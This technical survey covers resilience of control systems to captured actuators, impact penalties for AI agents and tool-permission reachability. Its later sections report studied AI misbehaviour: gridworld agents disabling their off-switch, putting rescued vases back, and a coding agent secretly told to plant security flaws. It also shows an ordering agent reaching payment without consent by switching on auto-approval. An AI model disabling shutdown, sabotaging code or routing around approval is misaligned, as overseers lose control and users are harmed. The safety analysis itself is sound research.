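An eigenvalue with a positive real part makes the system drift outward, and far enough from zero the drift is stronger than any bounded push. The doubling example has this problem beyond |x| = 2 even when the controller commands both actuators. A negative real part makes the system drift back toward zero, which helps it return but puts distant targets out of reach. In the two-tank example, the second tank could never hold an excess of more than 4 units.

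If Z is flat in some directions, two further conditions apply. The pushes in Z must pass the rank test, with Z in place of B. A′ must also have no real eigenvector v for which v′z is zero or negative for every z in Z. If such a v existed, the controller could never push the system forward along it.

Bouvier and Ornik note that most systems are not resilient in this sense, because few have eigenvalues whose real parts are all zero. It is usually more informative to ask which states a damaged system can still reach.

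### Actuators that are too strong to oppose

If a captured actuator can push harder in some direction than all the others combined, Z is empty. Bouvier and Ornik prove that the controller then cannot guarantee a return to zero. Near zero the drift is too weak to help, so the adversary can push the state away whatever the controller does.

One test of this uses a nine-variable model of a fighter jet. The jet can steer its engine thrust up and down or left and right, and each of these controls affects its axis more than all the other actuators combined, so the rest of the aircraft cannot cancel either one, though it can cancel any other single actuator. The model also has unstable drift, so no guarantee covers every starting state, but some useful recovery is still possible. For example, with the right outboard elevon (a control surface on the wing) captured, the jet can change its roll rate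 by up to 1.2 radians per second in either direction within a fifth of a second.

The same example shows that plots of reachable sets can mislead. When the damage started the jet rolling at 0.5 radians per second, a two-dimensional plot of the states reachable within a fifth of a second appeared to include steady flight, but the full nine-dimensional set did not contain it. That set was an inner approximation, which can leave out reachable states, so recovery in that time was not proven but might still have been possible.

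A system can fail the resilience test and still be safe. Take dx/dt = −x + u + w, where the controller sets u, up to 1 in magnitude, and the captured actuator sets w, up to 2. The controller cannot hold x at zero because the captured actuator is stronger. But if the controller always pushes back at full strength, a system that starts at zero stays within 1 of it, so it never reaches a dangerous set that begins at 5. A resilient system can also be unsafe, because the definition only requires it to reach its target and allows it to pass through a dangerous state on the way. Bouvier and Ornik leave that problem to future work.

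Designers can build a system with enough redundancy to survive the capture of an actuator. For systems that stay still when the actuators are off, Bouvier and Ornik (2020) show in *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* that surviving the capture of any single actuator takes more actuators than state variables. They also show that when the controlled and captured actuators have equal total energy budgets, the system can reach any target, given enough time, if BB′ − CC′ is positive definite, where B and C are the input matrices of the controlled and captured actuators.

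Whether the remaining actuators can overpower a captured one can depend on whether the limit is a cap on each actuator or an energy budget for each side. Suppose three actuators push along one line with strengths 1, 1 and 1.5, and an adversary captures the strongest. If each actuator has its own cap, the other two can push with a combined strength of 2 and overpower it. If the two sides have equal energy budgets, the test gives 1² + 1² − 1.5² = −0.25, and the adversary wins. The other two actuators have to share one budget, which reduces their combined effective strength to about 1.41, less than the captured actuator's 1.5.

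### How much a capture slows recovery

After an actuator is captured, a system that can still reach safety may take too long to get there. Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021) measure this delay in *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* by comparing two times. The nominal reach time T_N is the shortest time in which the healthy system can reach the target. The malfunctioning reach time T_M is the shortest time in which it can do so after the capture, when the adversary causes as much delay as it can. The *quantitative resilience* r_q is the smallest value of T_N/T_M over all starting states. A value of 1 means no delay, and a value of 0.25 means the system can take up to four times as long after the capture.

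With n equal actuators along one line and no drift, r_q is (n − 2)/n. The damaged system can take three times as long as the undamaged one with three actuators, and 1.25 times as long with ten.

Bouvier and Ornik's main example is a temperature controller for three neighbouring offices. In each room, the central heating and cooling unit can add or remove up to 350 watts, the door and window up to 300, and solar heating and losses through the outside wall up to 200. The rooms start 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 °C above the 20 °C target. A worker who stays late opens and closes the door and window in the first room, overriding the controller. In another version, a disgruntled worker takes over the central unit.

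| Condition | Cooling power left in the worst-affected room (watts) | Time until all rooms reach the target (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything obeys | 850 | 42.5 |
| Door and window switched off | 550 | about 60 |
| Door and window captured | 250 | 110.5 |
| Central unit switched off | 500 | about 70 |
| Central unit captured | 150 | about 200 |

The controller is 2.6 times slower when the door and window are captured, and 4.7 times slower when the central unit is captured. Switching the same equipment off would make it only about 1.4 and 1.7 times slower, respectively, so a building that could disconnect a captured unit would avoid most of the delay. Bouvier and Ornik computed the times for the healthy and captured systems, while the times with equipment switched off are rough estimates from their figures.

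These ratios apply to one starting temperature. Over all starting temperatures, Bouvier and Ornik put r_q between 0.166 and 0.979 for the door and window, so the worst slowdown would be at most 6 times. For the central unit, they put it between 0.1 and 0.37, so the worst slowdown would be at most 10 times. An earlier version, *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022), put the upper limit for the door and window at 10.3 times.

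The printed theorem behind the lower bounds uses the larger of two terms, but its proof supports only the smaller, so those bounds are less certain than the computed times. The wattages provide a check because the slowdown approaches the ratio of cooling powers very close to the target, where heat flow through the walls hardly matters. This ratio is 850/250, or 3.4, for the door and window and 850/150, or 5.7, for the central unit, both within the published limits.

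Counteracting a captured actuator takes energy as well as time. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) measures the extra control energy a system needs to reach its target, which matters more than time for a spacecraft with little fuel.

### Seeing the capture in time

Hájek's theorem assumes that the controller sees w and responds to it instantly. Bouvier, Panag and colleagues drop this assumption in a study of a 600-kilogram satellite that circles another to inspect it. The inspector should pass within 80 metres of its target but stay at least 50 metres away. It has five equally strong thrusters, and a computer error gives an adversary control of one of them.

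If thruster 4 is captured, the controller still has a push of at least 0.41 in every direction, on a scale where each thruster's full push is 1.41. The planned route needs less than 0.0005. If any other thruster is captured, the controller has no margin and the satellite cannot follow the route.

The thrusters' directions explain the difference. Two other thrusters can combine to overpower thruster 4. Thrusters 3 and 5 each have only one direct opponent of equal strength, so cancelling either one takes all the thrust the controller has in that direction. No other thruster pushes in the same direction as thruster 1 or 2, so if either were captured, the satellite would be stuck even if that thruster stayed off. A cut-off switch would therefore help with thrusters 3 and 5, but not with 1 and 2.

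To deal with delay, Bouvier, Panag and colleagues add a predictor that estimates where the satellite will be when a command takes effect. In simulation, the satellite with thruster 4 captured follows its route accurately. Each quarter of the circle takes 90 minutes, which leaves time to correct errors. In the doubling example, by contrast, a delay of one step leaves no viable state.

### Removing, capping, gating or guarding

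We can use the doubling example to compare directly what a designer can do with u_h. The table assumes that the controller can observe what a captured u_h is doing.

| Treatment of u_h | Recoverable states if u_h obeys | Recoverable states if an adversary captures u_h |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | \|x\| ≤ 2 | x = 0 only |
| Removed | \|x\| ≤ 1 | \|x\| ≤ 1 |
| Capped at 0.5 | \|x\| ≤ 1.5 | \|x\| ≤ 0.5 |
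| Gate that opens only when \|x\| > 1 | \|x\| ≤ 2 | \|x\| ≤ 1 |
| Full strength, with a cut-off that takes two steps | \|x\| ≤ 2 | \|x\| ≤ 0.25 |

Removing u_h gives up the states between 1 and 2 to protect the states below 1 from capture. Removal is therefore safer than keeping u_h at full strength if a capture is more likely than a disturbance that carries x between 1 and 2. If such a disturbance occurs in one run in 1,000 and a capture in one in 100, the designer should remove u_h. Removal is also the natural choice for a system that returns to safety without help.

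With a cap of r on u_h, the viable set is |x| ≤ 1 + r if u_h obeys the controller and |x| ≤ 1 − r if it does not, so raising r extends the first bound by as much as it reduces the second. A cap makes most sense when emergencies have a known maximum size. If no disturbance can carry x past 1.3, a cap of 0.3 is enough to recover from all of them, and any extra strength only helps an adversary. The cap also determines how much the sensor on u_h matters. Up to a cap of 0.5, the controller can protect the same states whether or not it sees w in time, but above 0.5, a controller that cannot see w in time has no viable states.

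The gate does best in the table because it opens only where u_s alone can no longer recover the system. An adversary who captures u_h therefore cannot use it to prevent a recovery that u_s could have made. The threshold does not have to be exact. A gate that opens when the measured x passes 1.25 gives the same two viable sets even if the gauge is off by up to 0.25 in either direction.

The gate's advantage disappears if the adversary can falsify the gauge by more than that, or can create the emergency. An adversary who also controls u_s can push x past 1 and open the gate. A gate that sticks shut has the same effect as removing the actuator, and the operator may discover the fault only in an emergency. A gate is therefore preferable when the measurement is independent of the controller and the other actuators cannot easily produce the condition that opens it.

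Keeping an actuator at full strength under guard means watching it and cutting it off when it misbehaves. Until the cut-off takes effect, the controller can at best cancel each push, and x still doubles every step. If the cut-off takes d steps, x has to be within 1/2ᵈ of zero when the capture begins. A guard is most useful when the system changes slowly, the other actuators can overpower the captured one, and nobody can specify in advance when the actuator will be needed.

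*Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) applies this approach to a plant where two pneumatic cylinders push coloured parts into bins. An attacker takes over one or both cylinders. Before the attack is detected, the supervisor can still block a step that would complete a wrong delivery. After detection, it permits only manual sorting, so the plant keeps running without the captured cylinders. This works because a person can do the cylinders' job and sorting can be delayed.

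### Emergency actuators that are themselves hazardous

The vent on the chemical tank can be needed for recovery, but it is also hazardous. Shutting down from full inflow adds 4 cubic metres, so once the tank holds 36, a shutdown without venting comes too late. However, venting 5 cubic metres or more is itself a catastrophe.

Limiting the vent to half a cubic metre a minute saves only tanks that hold less than 37.75 cubic metres. Letting it run at its full rate of 3 cubic metres a minute, but capping the total release at 4, saves every tank that has not yet overflowed. A captured vent could then release at most 4 cubic metres, which is below the dangerous amount. The total cap is better for recovery because an almost full tank has to release a lot quickly. If the liquid is explosive, however, the designer may have to limit the rate instead and accept that some tanks will overflow.

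A gate can reduce how much the vent has to release. If it opens as soon as x₁ + q² reaches the barrier value of 40, and the pump starts to shut down at the same time, almost no liquid has to escape. If it opens only when the tank is nearly full at full inflow, almost 4 cubic metres have to escape. The gate should therefore measure the inflow as well as the level.

An attacker who controls the pump can keep the gate open by continuing to fill the tank, so the gate also needs the total cap. The attacker can also use up the allowance, leaving the vent locked for the next emergency. Someone then has to decide whether to reset the allowance, and the plant should not restart until they do.

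## Weighing prevented harm against lost outcomes

Locking the vent on a chemical tank prevents a large release, but it also means losing the tank whenever only venting could save it. To decide whether such a restriction is worthwhile, a designer has to compare the outcomes it rules out with those it leaves attainable.

### Volume

The simplest measure is the volume of the reachable set after the restriction, divided by the volume before. If the restriction only removes commands, it cannot enlarge the reachable set, so this ratio lies between 0 and 1.

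Measuring a reachable set by volume gives worthless and harmful states the same weight as useful ones. In the plant's original ten-minute set, x₁ + x₂ lies between 10 and 30, which gives an area of 400. Capping the total release just below 5 cubic metres cuts the area to about 100, but the operator loses nothing of value because every state removed was in the dangerous set.

Locking the vent has the opposite problem. It fixes x₂ at 0, so the reachable set becomes a line segment with no area. But the operator can still bring the tank to any level from 10 to 30 cubic metres, which may be all the owner needs. The range along x₁ falls only from 30 cubic metres to 20, because the operator can no longer empty the tank.

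Volume ratios are also hard to compare between systems with different numbers of state variables. If a restriction shortens the reach by 10 percent in every direction, the volume falls by 19 percent with two variables and by 72 percent with twelve.

### The trade-off curve

An operator can be in only one state at a time, so the best reachable state often matters more than the number of reachable states. Let g(x) be the benefit of state x and w(x) the harm it does. For a cap r on the hazardous actuator, define

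G(r) = the largest g(x) in the reachable set under r
W(r) = the largest w(x) in the same set

G(r) is the benefit a competent operator can achieve under cap r, and W(r) is the harm a faulty or hostile controller can cause under it. Loosening the cap cannot reduce either. Plotting G against W for every r gives the trade-off curve. Where the curve is smooth, its slope G′(r)/W′(r) is the benefit lost per unit of harm prevented when the designer tightens the cap slightly.

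The two-tank example shows that the curve can also have jumps. Suppose the harmless pump's cap stays at 1 and the useful task is to raise x₂ to 1.5 as fast as possible.

| Cap on the hazardous pump | Steps needed to bring x₂ to 1.5 | Level x₂ can approach under a hostile controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 3.34 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.29 | 3 | 2.58 |
| 0.07 | 4 | 2.14 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 |

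Lowering the cap from 1 to 0.67 does not slow the task. Keeping x₂ below 3, where the danger starts, adds one step. A cap of 0.5 is just low enough to do this, but 0.29 is better because it adds a margin of safety without slowing the task further. Safety also slowed the platoon of vehicles in the earlier case study, which took longer to settle at its target speed.

If the controller is captured with probability p, and the benefit G(r) and harm W(r) are measured in the same unit, the designer can choose r to maximize (1 − p)G(r) − pW(r). Often there is no common unit. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between a leaked customer record and either dollars or a regulatory breach. They set a separate tolerance for each kind of harm and calculate how much is lost by tightening each one.

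In their model, a safeguard of size c multiplies a recoverable harm by e^(−λc), where λ measures the safeguard's effectiveness. Reducing the harm from H to a tolerance B takes c = (1/λ) ln(H/B). If each unit of the safeguard costs κ, the marginal cost of lowering the tolerance is κ/(λB). Each halving of the tolerance costs the same amount but prevents half as much harm as the previous one, so the cost per unit of harm prevented keeps rising. In their illustrative example, lowering the tolerance for data harm costs 0.48 per unit at a tolerance of 2.5, and would cost 0.96 at 1.25.

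### Relative reachability

A cap that a designer sets in advance can make states unreachable, but so can an AI agent's own actions, such as breaking something. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) discourage such actions in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, by subtracting β·d(s; s′) from the reward at each step. Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

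They first define how reachable one state is from another. In a world without chance, R(x; y) = γᴺ, where N is the fewest steps from x to y and γ is 1 or slightly less. If y cannot be reached, R is 0. *Relative reachability* is then

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

where the sum runs over all |S| states. With γ = 1, this is the share of states that are reachable from the baseline but no longer from the current state. It is therefore a kind of volume, except that newly reachable states do not make up for lost ones. With γ below 1, it also penalizes changes that are reversible but take time to undo.

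A simpler penalty, 1 − R(s; s′), measures only how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, uses the example of a robot making an omelette to explain why this fails. The robot has to break eggs, which is irreversible and brings the penalty to its maximum, so the penalty no longer discourages the robot from breaking other things.

Krakovna and colleagues tested both penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a longer route leaves it movable. Neither route lets the agent and the box both return to their starting positions, so the simpler penalty was the same for both routes and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route because pushing the box into the corner makes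 more states unreachable.

Relative reachability grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. Ten vases that can each be intact or broken have 1,024 possible combinations. Breaking the first vase makes half of them unreachable, breaking the second removes another quarter of the total, and breaking the tenth removes only 0.1 percent. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which could correct this. Another solution is to count one goal per vase instead of every combination.

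### Choosing the baseline

Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, the obvious choice, gives the agent an incentive to prevent changes that would happen without it. In a gridworld with a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a customer who will eat it. With this baseline, the relative-reachability agent took the dish off the belt, since eating sushi is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

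Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but creates another. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. This behavior, called *offsetting*, disappeared for relative reachability with γ = 1 and a penalty only on losses of reachability, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty.

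The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in the latest step only. The penalty applies to each change once, when the agent makes it. Relative reachability with this baseline avoided both problems. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase falling after the agent puts it on a moving belt, the calculation also has to simulate what follows from each choice.

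Doing nothing is not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if its driver does nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no harm. Similarly, if a plant will overflow without intervention, a large release through the vent can look harmless compared with the overflow.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, let Q_i(s, a) be the total reward the agent could still earn if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Rewards further in the future count for less. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing, then

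Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |
Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)
New reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the reward for the main task. This is *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. An irreversible change costs a lot only if it affects the agent's ability to pursue many of the goals.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose an agent is about to be shut down and can disable its off-switch. Staying on would make it better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch.

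Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds to test whether an agent would push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. They generated the auxiliary goals at random.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP, with simulated consequences | None |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability, with a never-acted baseline | Off-switch, vase |
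| AUP with a starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP with a never-acted baseline | Vase |
| AUP penalizing only losses | Off-switch |
| AUP comparing only the next step | Off-switch |

The last failure arises because the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing in the first, it can still disable the switch in the second. With Turner and colleagues' discount rate, the goal of staying on is worth 250 if the agent acts now and 249 if it waits one step, so the penalty is 1 instead of 250. Simulating inaction until the shutdown happens fixes this.

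Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it also uses a stepwise baseline and penalizes gains. These results are therefore better evidence about the baseline and the treatment of gains than about whether to count states or goals.

### Low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from the whole world instead of the agent's options. Their agent maximizes

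U = u − μR

where u is its ordinary goal, R is its impact on the world and μ is a weight. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that no amount of success can pay for an unlimited impact.

The baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. To make this a real possibility, the start signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. R measures how much the future differs between the case where the signal arrives (X) and the case where it doesn't (not-X).

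Every action changes the position of some atoms, so the comparison has to ignore trivial differences. One proposal describes each world by a list V of perhaps billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. R is then the largest difference between P(V | X) and P(V | not-X) across all possible values of V. The hope is that a powerful AI could not take over the world without affecting many of these facts.

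Taking the largest single difference has a serious flaw because it can miss a complete change in the possible futures. If the future is spread evenly over a million possible lists without the AI, and over a completely different million with it, the largest difference in probability is only one in a million. Adding up the differences over all lists would reveal the change. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of their measure could also work.

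They also propose checking whether knowing X changes the expected value of any of a large set of utility functions, which anticipates AUP. They also suggest measuring how much future evidence an observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever been on. An AI that left almost no trace would count as having had little impact.

### What the measures miss

All of these measures depend on someone's choice of states, goals or facts. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in one gridworld. This suggests that the choice need not be precise when, as in their experiment, each goal assigns rewards to complete states of a tiny world, including the person in it. AUP measures changes in the agent's own abilities. If the description of a chemical plant leaves out the neighbors, poisoning them may change none of those abilities and incur no penalty. For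 a hazard-class actuator, the description must therefore include the people it can hurt.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) specifies what the agent may change in each of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, instead of using a general measure of impact. Across 11 language models, 15.2 percent of runs caused an unauthorized side effect, as did 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8 percent for ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4 percent for the others. Task-specific rules give clear results, but someone has to write them for every task, and general impact measures are meant to avoid that work.

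Small impacts can also add up. Under a stepwise baseline, each comparison starts from a state that the agent has already changed. If nothing else changes the environment and every step has the same weight, splitting a change into small steps does not reduce the total penalty. But nothing limits that total. An agent that receives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.9 for each cubic metre it vents will empty the tank. A designer can prevent this by capping the total penalty, just as a cap on the total amount vented limits a slow release.

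Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how two agents can hide their joint impact. If each would take over the whole task when the other stopped, each can calculate that its own actions make almost no difference, even though together they may change a great deal. Comparing the outcome with a world that has neither agent would reveal their joint impact.

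### Blocked benefits

Requiring low impact can also block the good an agent is meant to do. Curing cancer changes death rates, and Arbital points out that an agent could lower its measured impact by killing enough other people to keep those rates constant. Exempting all consequences of the cure would avoid this but would permit too much, including a cure that replicates and consumes the biosphere. Separating the acceptable consequences from the rest requires a value judgement, which the low-impact approach was supposed to avoid. Arbital suggests that the measure could still show operators a plan's largest effects before they approve it.

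The weight of the penalty, λ, also matters. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Its reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 it never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This works only if the useful plan earns more reward per unit of penalty than the harmful one. Otherwise, lowering λ makes the harmful plan worthwhile first.

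*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts λ automatically for language-model agents. Several weaker models score each proposed action and a safe default, and the penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed, α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size. If the default is harmless and the scores always distinguish it from other actions, the average harm eventually falls to α or below.

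They tested the method on a text adventure game that comes with labels for unethical choices.

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest choice | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Cutting violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent did not detectably reduce the reward, but cutting them to 6.2 percent reduced it by about a quarter. The exact shape of this measured trade-off curve is unclear because there were only ten runs per setting and the reward had uncertainties of 7 to 13 points.

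In the other test, a coding agent had secret instructions to insert security flaws in about half of its most thorough solutions. Always using the minimal solution solved 12 percent of 300 problems with no flaws, and always using the thorough one solved 29 percent, with flaws in 55 percent. With a target of 5 percent flaws, the method met the target and solved 14.3 percent. Choosing randomly between the minimal and thorough solutions, at odds that give the same flaw rate, would solve about 13.5 percent. At every target tested, the method solved only about one to four more problems than this random choice would. It controlled the rate of harm well but recovered little of the benefit lost by limiting harm.

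Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after a harmful action, which is too late if the first harm is irreversible.

### Can review replace prevention?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that review and reversibility cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Their model has three safeguards: review (c₁), reversibility (c₂) and prevention (c₃), which is the fraction of irreversible catastrophic actions that the designer makes impossible. Review and reversibility reduce recoverable harm, but only prevention affects catastrophic harm, which is multiplied by 1 − c₃.

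They call a design acceptable if its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases, stays within a tolerance. If a catastrophe costs at least θ and has probability p, the expected shortfall without prevention is at least

θ · min{ 1, p/0.01 }

In the illustrative example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.0059, so the shortfall is at least about $30,000. The simulated shortfall is $148,000, because most catastrophes cost more than the minimum. Both figures exceed the $2,500 tolerance, so no amount of review or reversibility is enough.

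The theorem is correct, but the model assumes most of its conclusion. One of its assumptions is that review has no effect on catastrophic harm. Nagaraj and Lee concede that if review sometimes blocks a catastrophic action, it can partly replace prevention.

In the example, review could replace prevention almost completely. If review blocks a fraction q of catastrophic actions, whatever their size, it multiplies the shortfall by 1 − q, just as prevention multiplies it by 1 − c₃. If we ignore recoverable harm, either one meets the tolerance when its fraction, q or c₃, reaches about 98.3 percent.

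A better argument for prevention is that an adversary can keep trying. If review misses 1.7 percent of catastrophic actions and its errors are independent, an adversary who makes 100 attempts has an 82 percent chance of getting at least one through. Repeated attempts do not help an agent that lacks the necessary permission, unless it finds a way to get that permission.

A later version of the argument concerns monitoring while the agent runs. If irreversible acts occur at a rate Λ, the probability of at least one by time T is 1 − e^(−ΛT). At one act per 1,000 days, that is 31 percent over a year. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that no monitoring can lower this probability, but they again assume that the monitor cannot affect Λ. A monitor that switched the agent off halfway through the year would lower the probability to 17 percent.

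Their defence is that an irreversible act takes no time, so no monitor can interrupt it. But an instantaneous act can still have warning signs. Their model includes periods in which the agent is misbehaving, and irreversible acts may be more common in those periods. A monitor that detected such a period and stopped the agent could then prevent some catastrophes.

They also classify similar safeguards differently. A human-approval gate that delays an action counts as review in one place, while a confirmation step before an irreversible action counts as prevention in another. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a software guard that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. POLAR could fall into either category. If every safeguard that acts beforehand counts as prevention, the conclusion is true almost by definition.

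A safeguard that acts only after an irreversible command has taken effect does not change the admissible controls U, so it cannot make the resulting state unreachable. Preventing that state requires a safeguard that acts earlier, but that safeguard need not remove the actuator entirely. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a limit on trade size at the gateway to an exchange, which still allows smaller trades.

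The model also applies a fixed penalty to each unit of prevention, regardless of what the blocked action was useful for. For the chemical tank, that penalty would have to account for every overflow that only the vent could have prevented.

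## Software agents: tools, permissions and chains of actions

Removing a permission prevents an outcome only if the agent has no other way to bring it about, and software agents often have another way. They act through tools, which are programs they can call to search the web, send an email or move money, and the output of one tool can make another usable. To find out what removing a tool prevents, an analyst therefore has to examine whole chains of calls.

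### Facts and tools

A software state is usually easier to describe as a set of facts, such as "a draft order exists", than as a list of numbers. Each tool has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the agent can call it, and *effects*, the facts that hold afterwards. The admissible controls U are the tools that the agent is able and permitted to call.

Take an agent that orders supplies for a company. It starts with two facts, an employee's request and a manager's consent, and has six tools:

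| Tool | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *search* | request | supplier |
| *draft* | supplier | draft order |
| *approve* | draft order, consent | approval |
| *edit-settings* | none | auto-approval switched on |
| *auto-approve* | draft order, auto-approval switched on | approval |
| *pay* | approval | payment |

A short procedure finds every reachable fact:

1. Start with the facts that hold at the beginning.
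2. Find every tool whose preconditions are all in the collection, and add its effects.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing new appears.

The first pass adds the supplier and the auto-approval setting. The second adds the draft, the third the approval and the fourth the payment, which is therefore reachable. The fifth adds nothing, so the procedure stops.

The procedure is fast because no tool in this model deletes a fact. Calling one tool therefore never makes another unusable, so the agent loses nothing by calling every tool it can, and the analyst can ignore the order of the calls. Every pass except the last adds at least one fact, so with 50 possible facts the procedure needs at most 51 passes, even though there are about 10¹⁵ possible states.

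Real tools can delete facts, but the procedure ignores this. For example, if an agent has two approved orders and the first payment would use up the company's budget, the procedure finds both payments, although the agent can make only one. Ignoring deletions therefore gives an outer approximation, as long as no tool requires a fact to be absent. When the procedure finds a payment, the analyst still has to check that a real chain of calls leads to it.

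If *approve* is removed, the agent can still search, draft, edit the settings, auto-approve and pay. This takes five calls instead of four, so the removal barely delays the payment. Similarly, in the two-tank example, the harmless pump could replace the hazardous one. Removing *approve* also makes matters worse in one respect, because it was the only tool that required the manager's consent.

### Choosing which tools to remove

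There are two routes to payment. One uses *search*, *draft*, *approve* and *pay*, and the other uses *search*, *draft*, *edit-settings*, *auto-approve* and *pay*. To prevent payment, a designer has to remove at least one tool from each route. Five sets of tools do this without removing more than necessary:

| Tools removed | Can the agent still produce a draft? |
|---|---|
| *search* | No |
| *draft* | No |
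| *pay* | Yes |
| *approve* and *edit-settings* | Yes |
| *approve* and *auto-approve* | Yes |

If the agent's job is only to prepare orders, removing *pay* is the simplest choice. But the company may want the agent to pay for orders that the manager has accepted. To check whether the agent can pay without the manager's consent, the analyst can run the procedure again with only the request as a starting fact. Payment is still reachable, through auto-approval. Removing either *edit-settings* or *auto-approve* makes payment unreachable without consent, and the agent can still pay through *approve* when the manager consents.

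Computer security analysts have studied the same problem with *attack graphs*, which show how an intruder could combine small steps, such as exploiting flaws in several computers, to reach a goal. Specialists used to draw these graphs by hand, which *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* describes as impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Its method generates them automatically with model checking, which searches all the states of a formal model.

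Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, look for the smallest set of actions whose removal keeps the attacker from the goal. This is a *minimum hitting set* problem, because the set must include at least one action from every route to the goal. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, and Sheyner and Wing use approximate solutions. If every tool had one precondition and one effect, the analyst could instead use fast, standard minimum-cut algorithms for networks.

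Jha, Sheyner and Wing's *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* gives a greedy algorithm with a proven limit on how far its answer can be from the best one. The usual greedy method for hitting sets repeatedly picks the item that appears in the most remaining sets. For the ordering agent, *search*, *draft* and *pay* tie because each is on both routes, so the method might remove *search* and make the agent useless. A designer should therefore first exclude the tools that useful work requires from the candidates for removal.

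Small cuts are easy to find by testing every small set of tools. An agent with 100 tools has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and a computer can test each one with the fast procedure.

### When agents can create accounts and pass on rights

Unlike the ordering agent, many computer systems have no fixed list of possible facts, because users can create new files and accounts and give one another rights to them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, showed how much harder this makes the problem.

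Harrison and colleagues model access rights as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not contain it. They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

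The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape and owns the subject for the next square. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its square and, if the machine is there, the machine's internal state. Commands reproduce the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever the machine moves past the last existing square. The system leaks a particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary machine will do so.

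Analysts can still prove that a particular system is safe. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, in which rights can spread only by a few fixed rules. An algorithm can decide whether their system is safe in time proportional to its size.

Forbidding the creation of subjects and objects makes it decidable whether a right can spread, but Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is still as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Exact answers probably take exponential time. A system with 20 programs, 1,000 files and 5 kinds of right has 102,000 possible permissions, too many to check every combination. Ignoring deletions gives a much faster approximation that can only overestimate how far a right spreads, so if it shows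 that the right cannot spread, no exact answer is needed.

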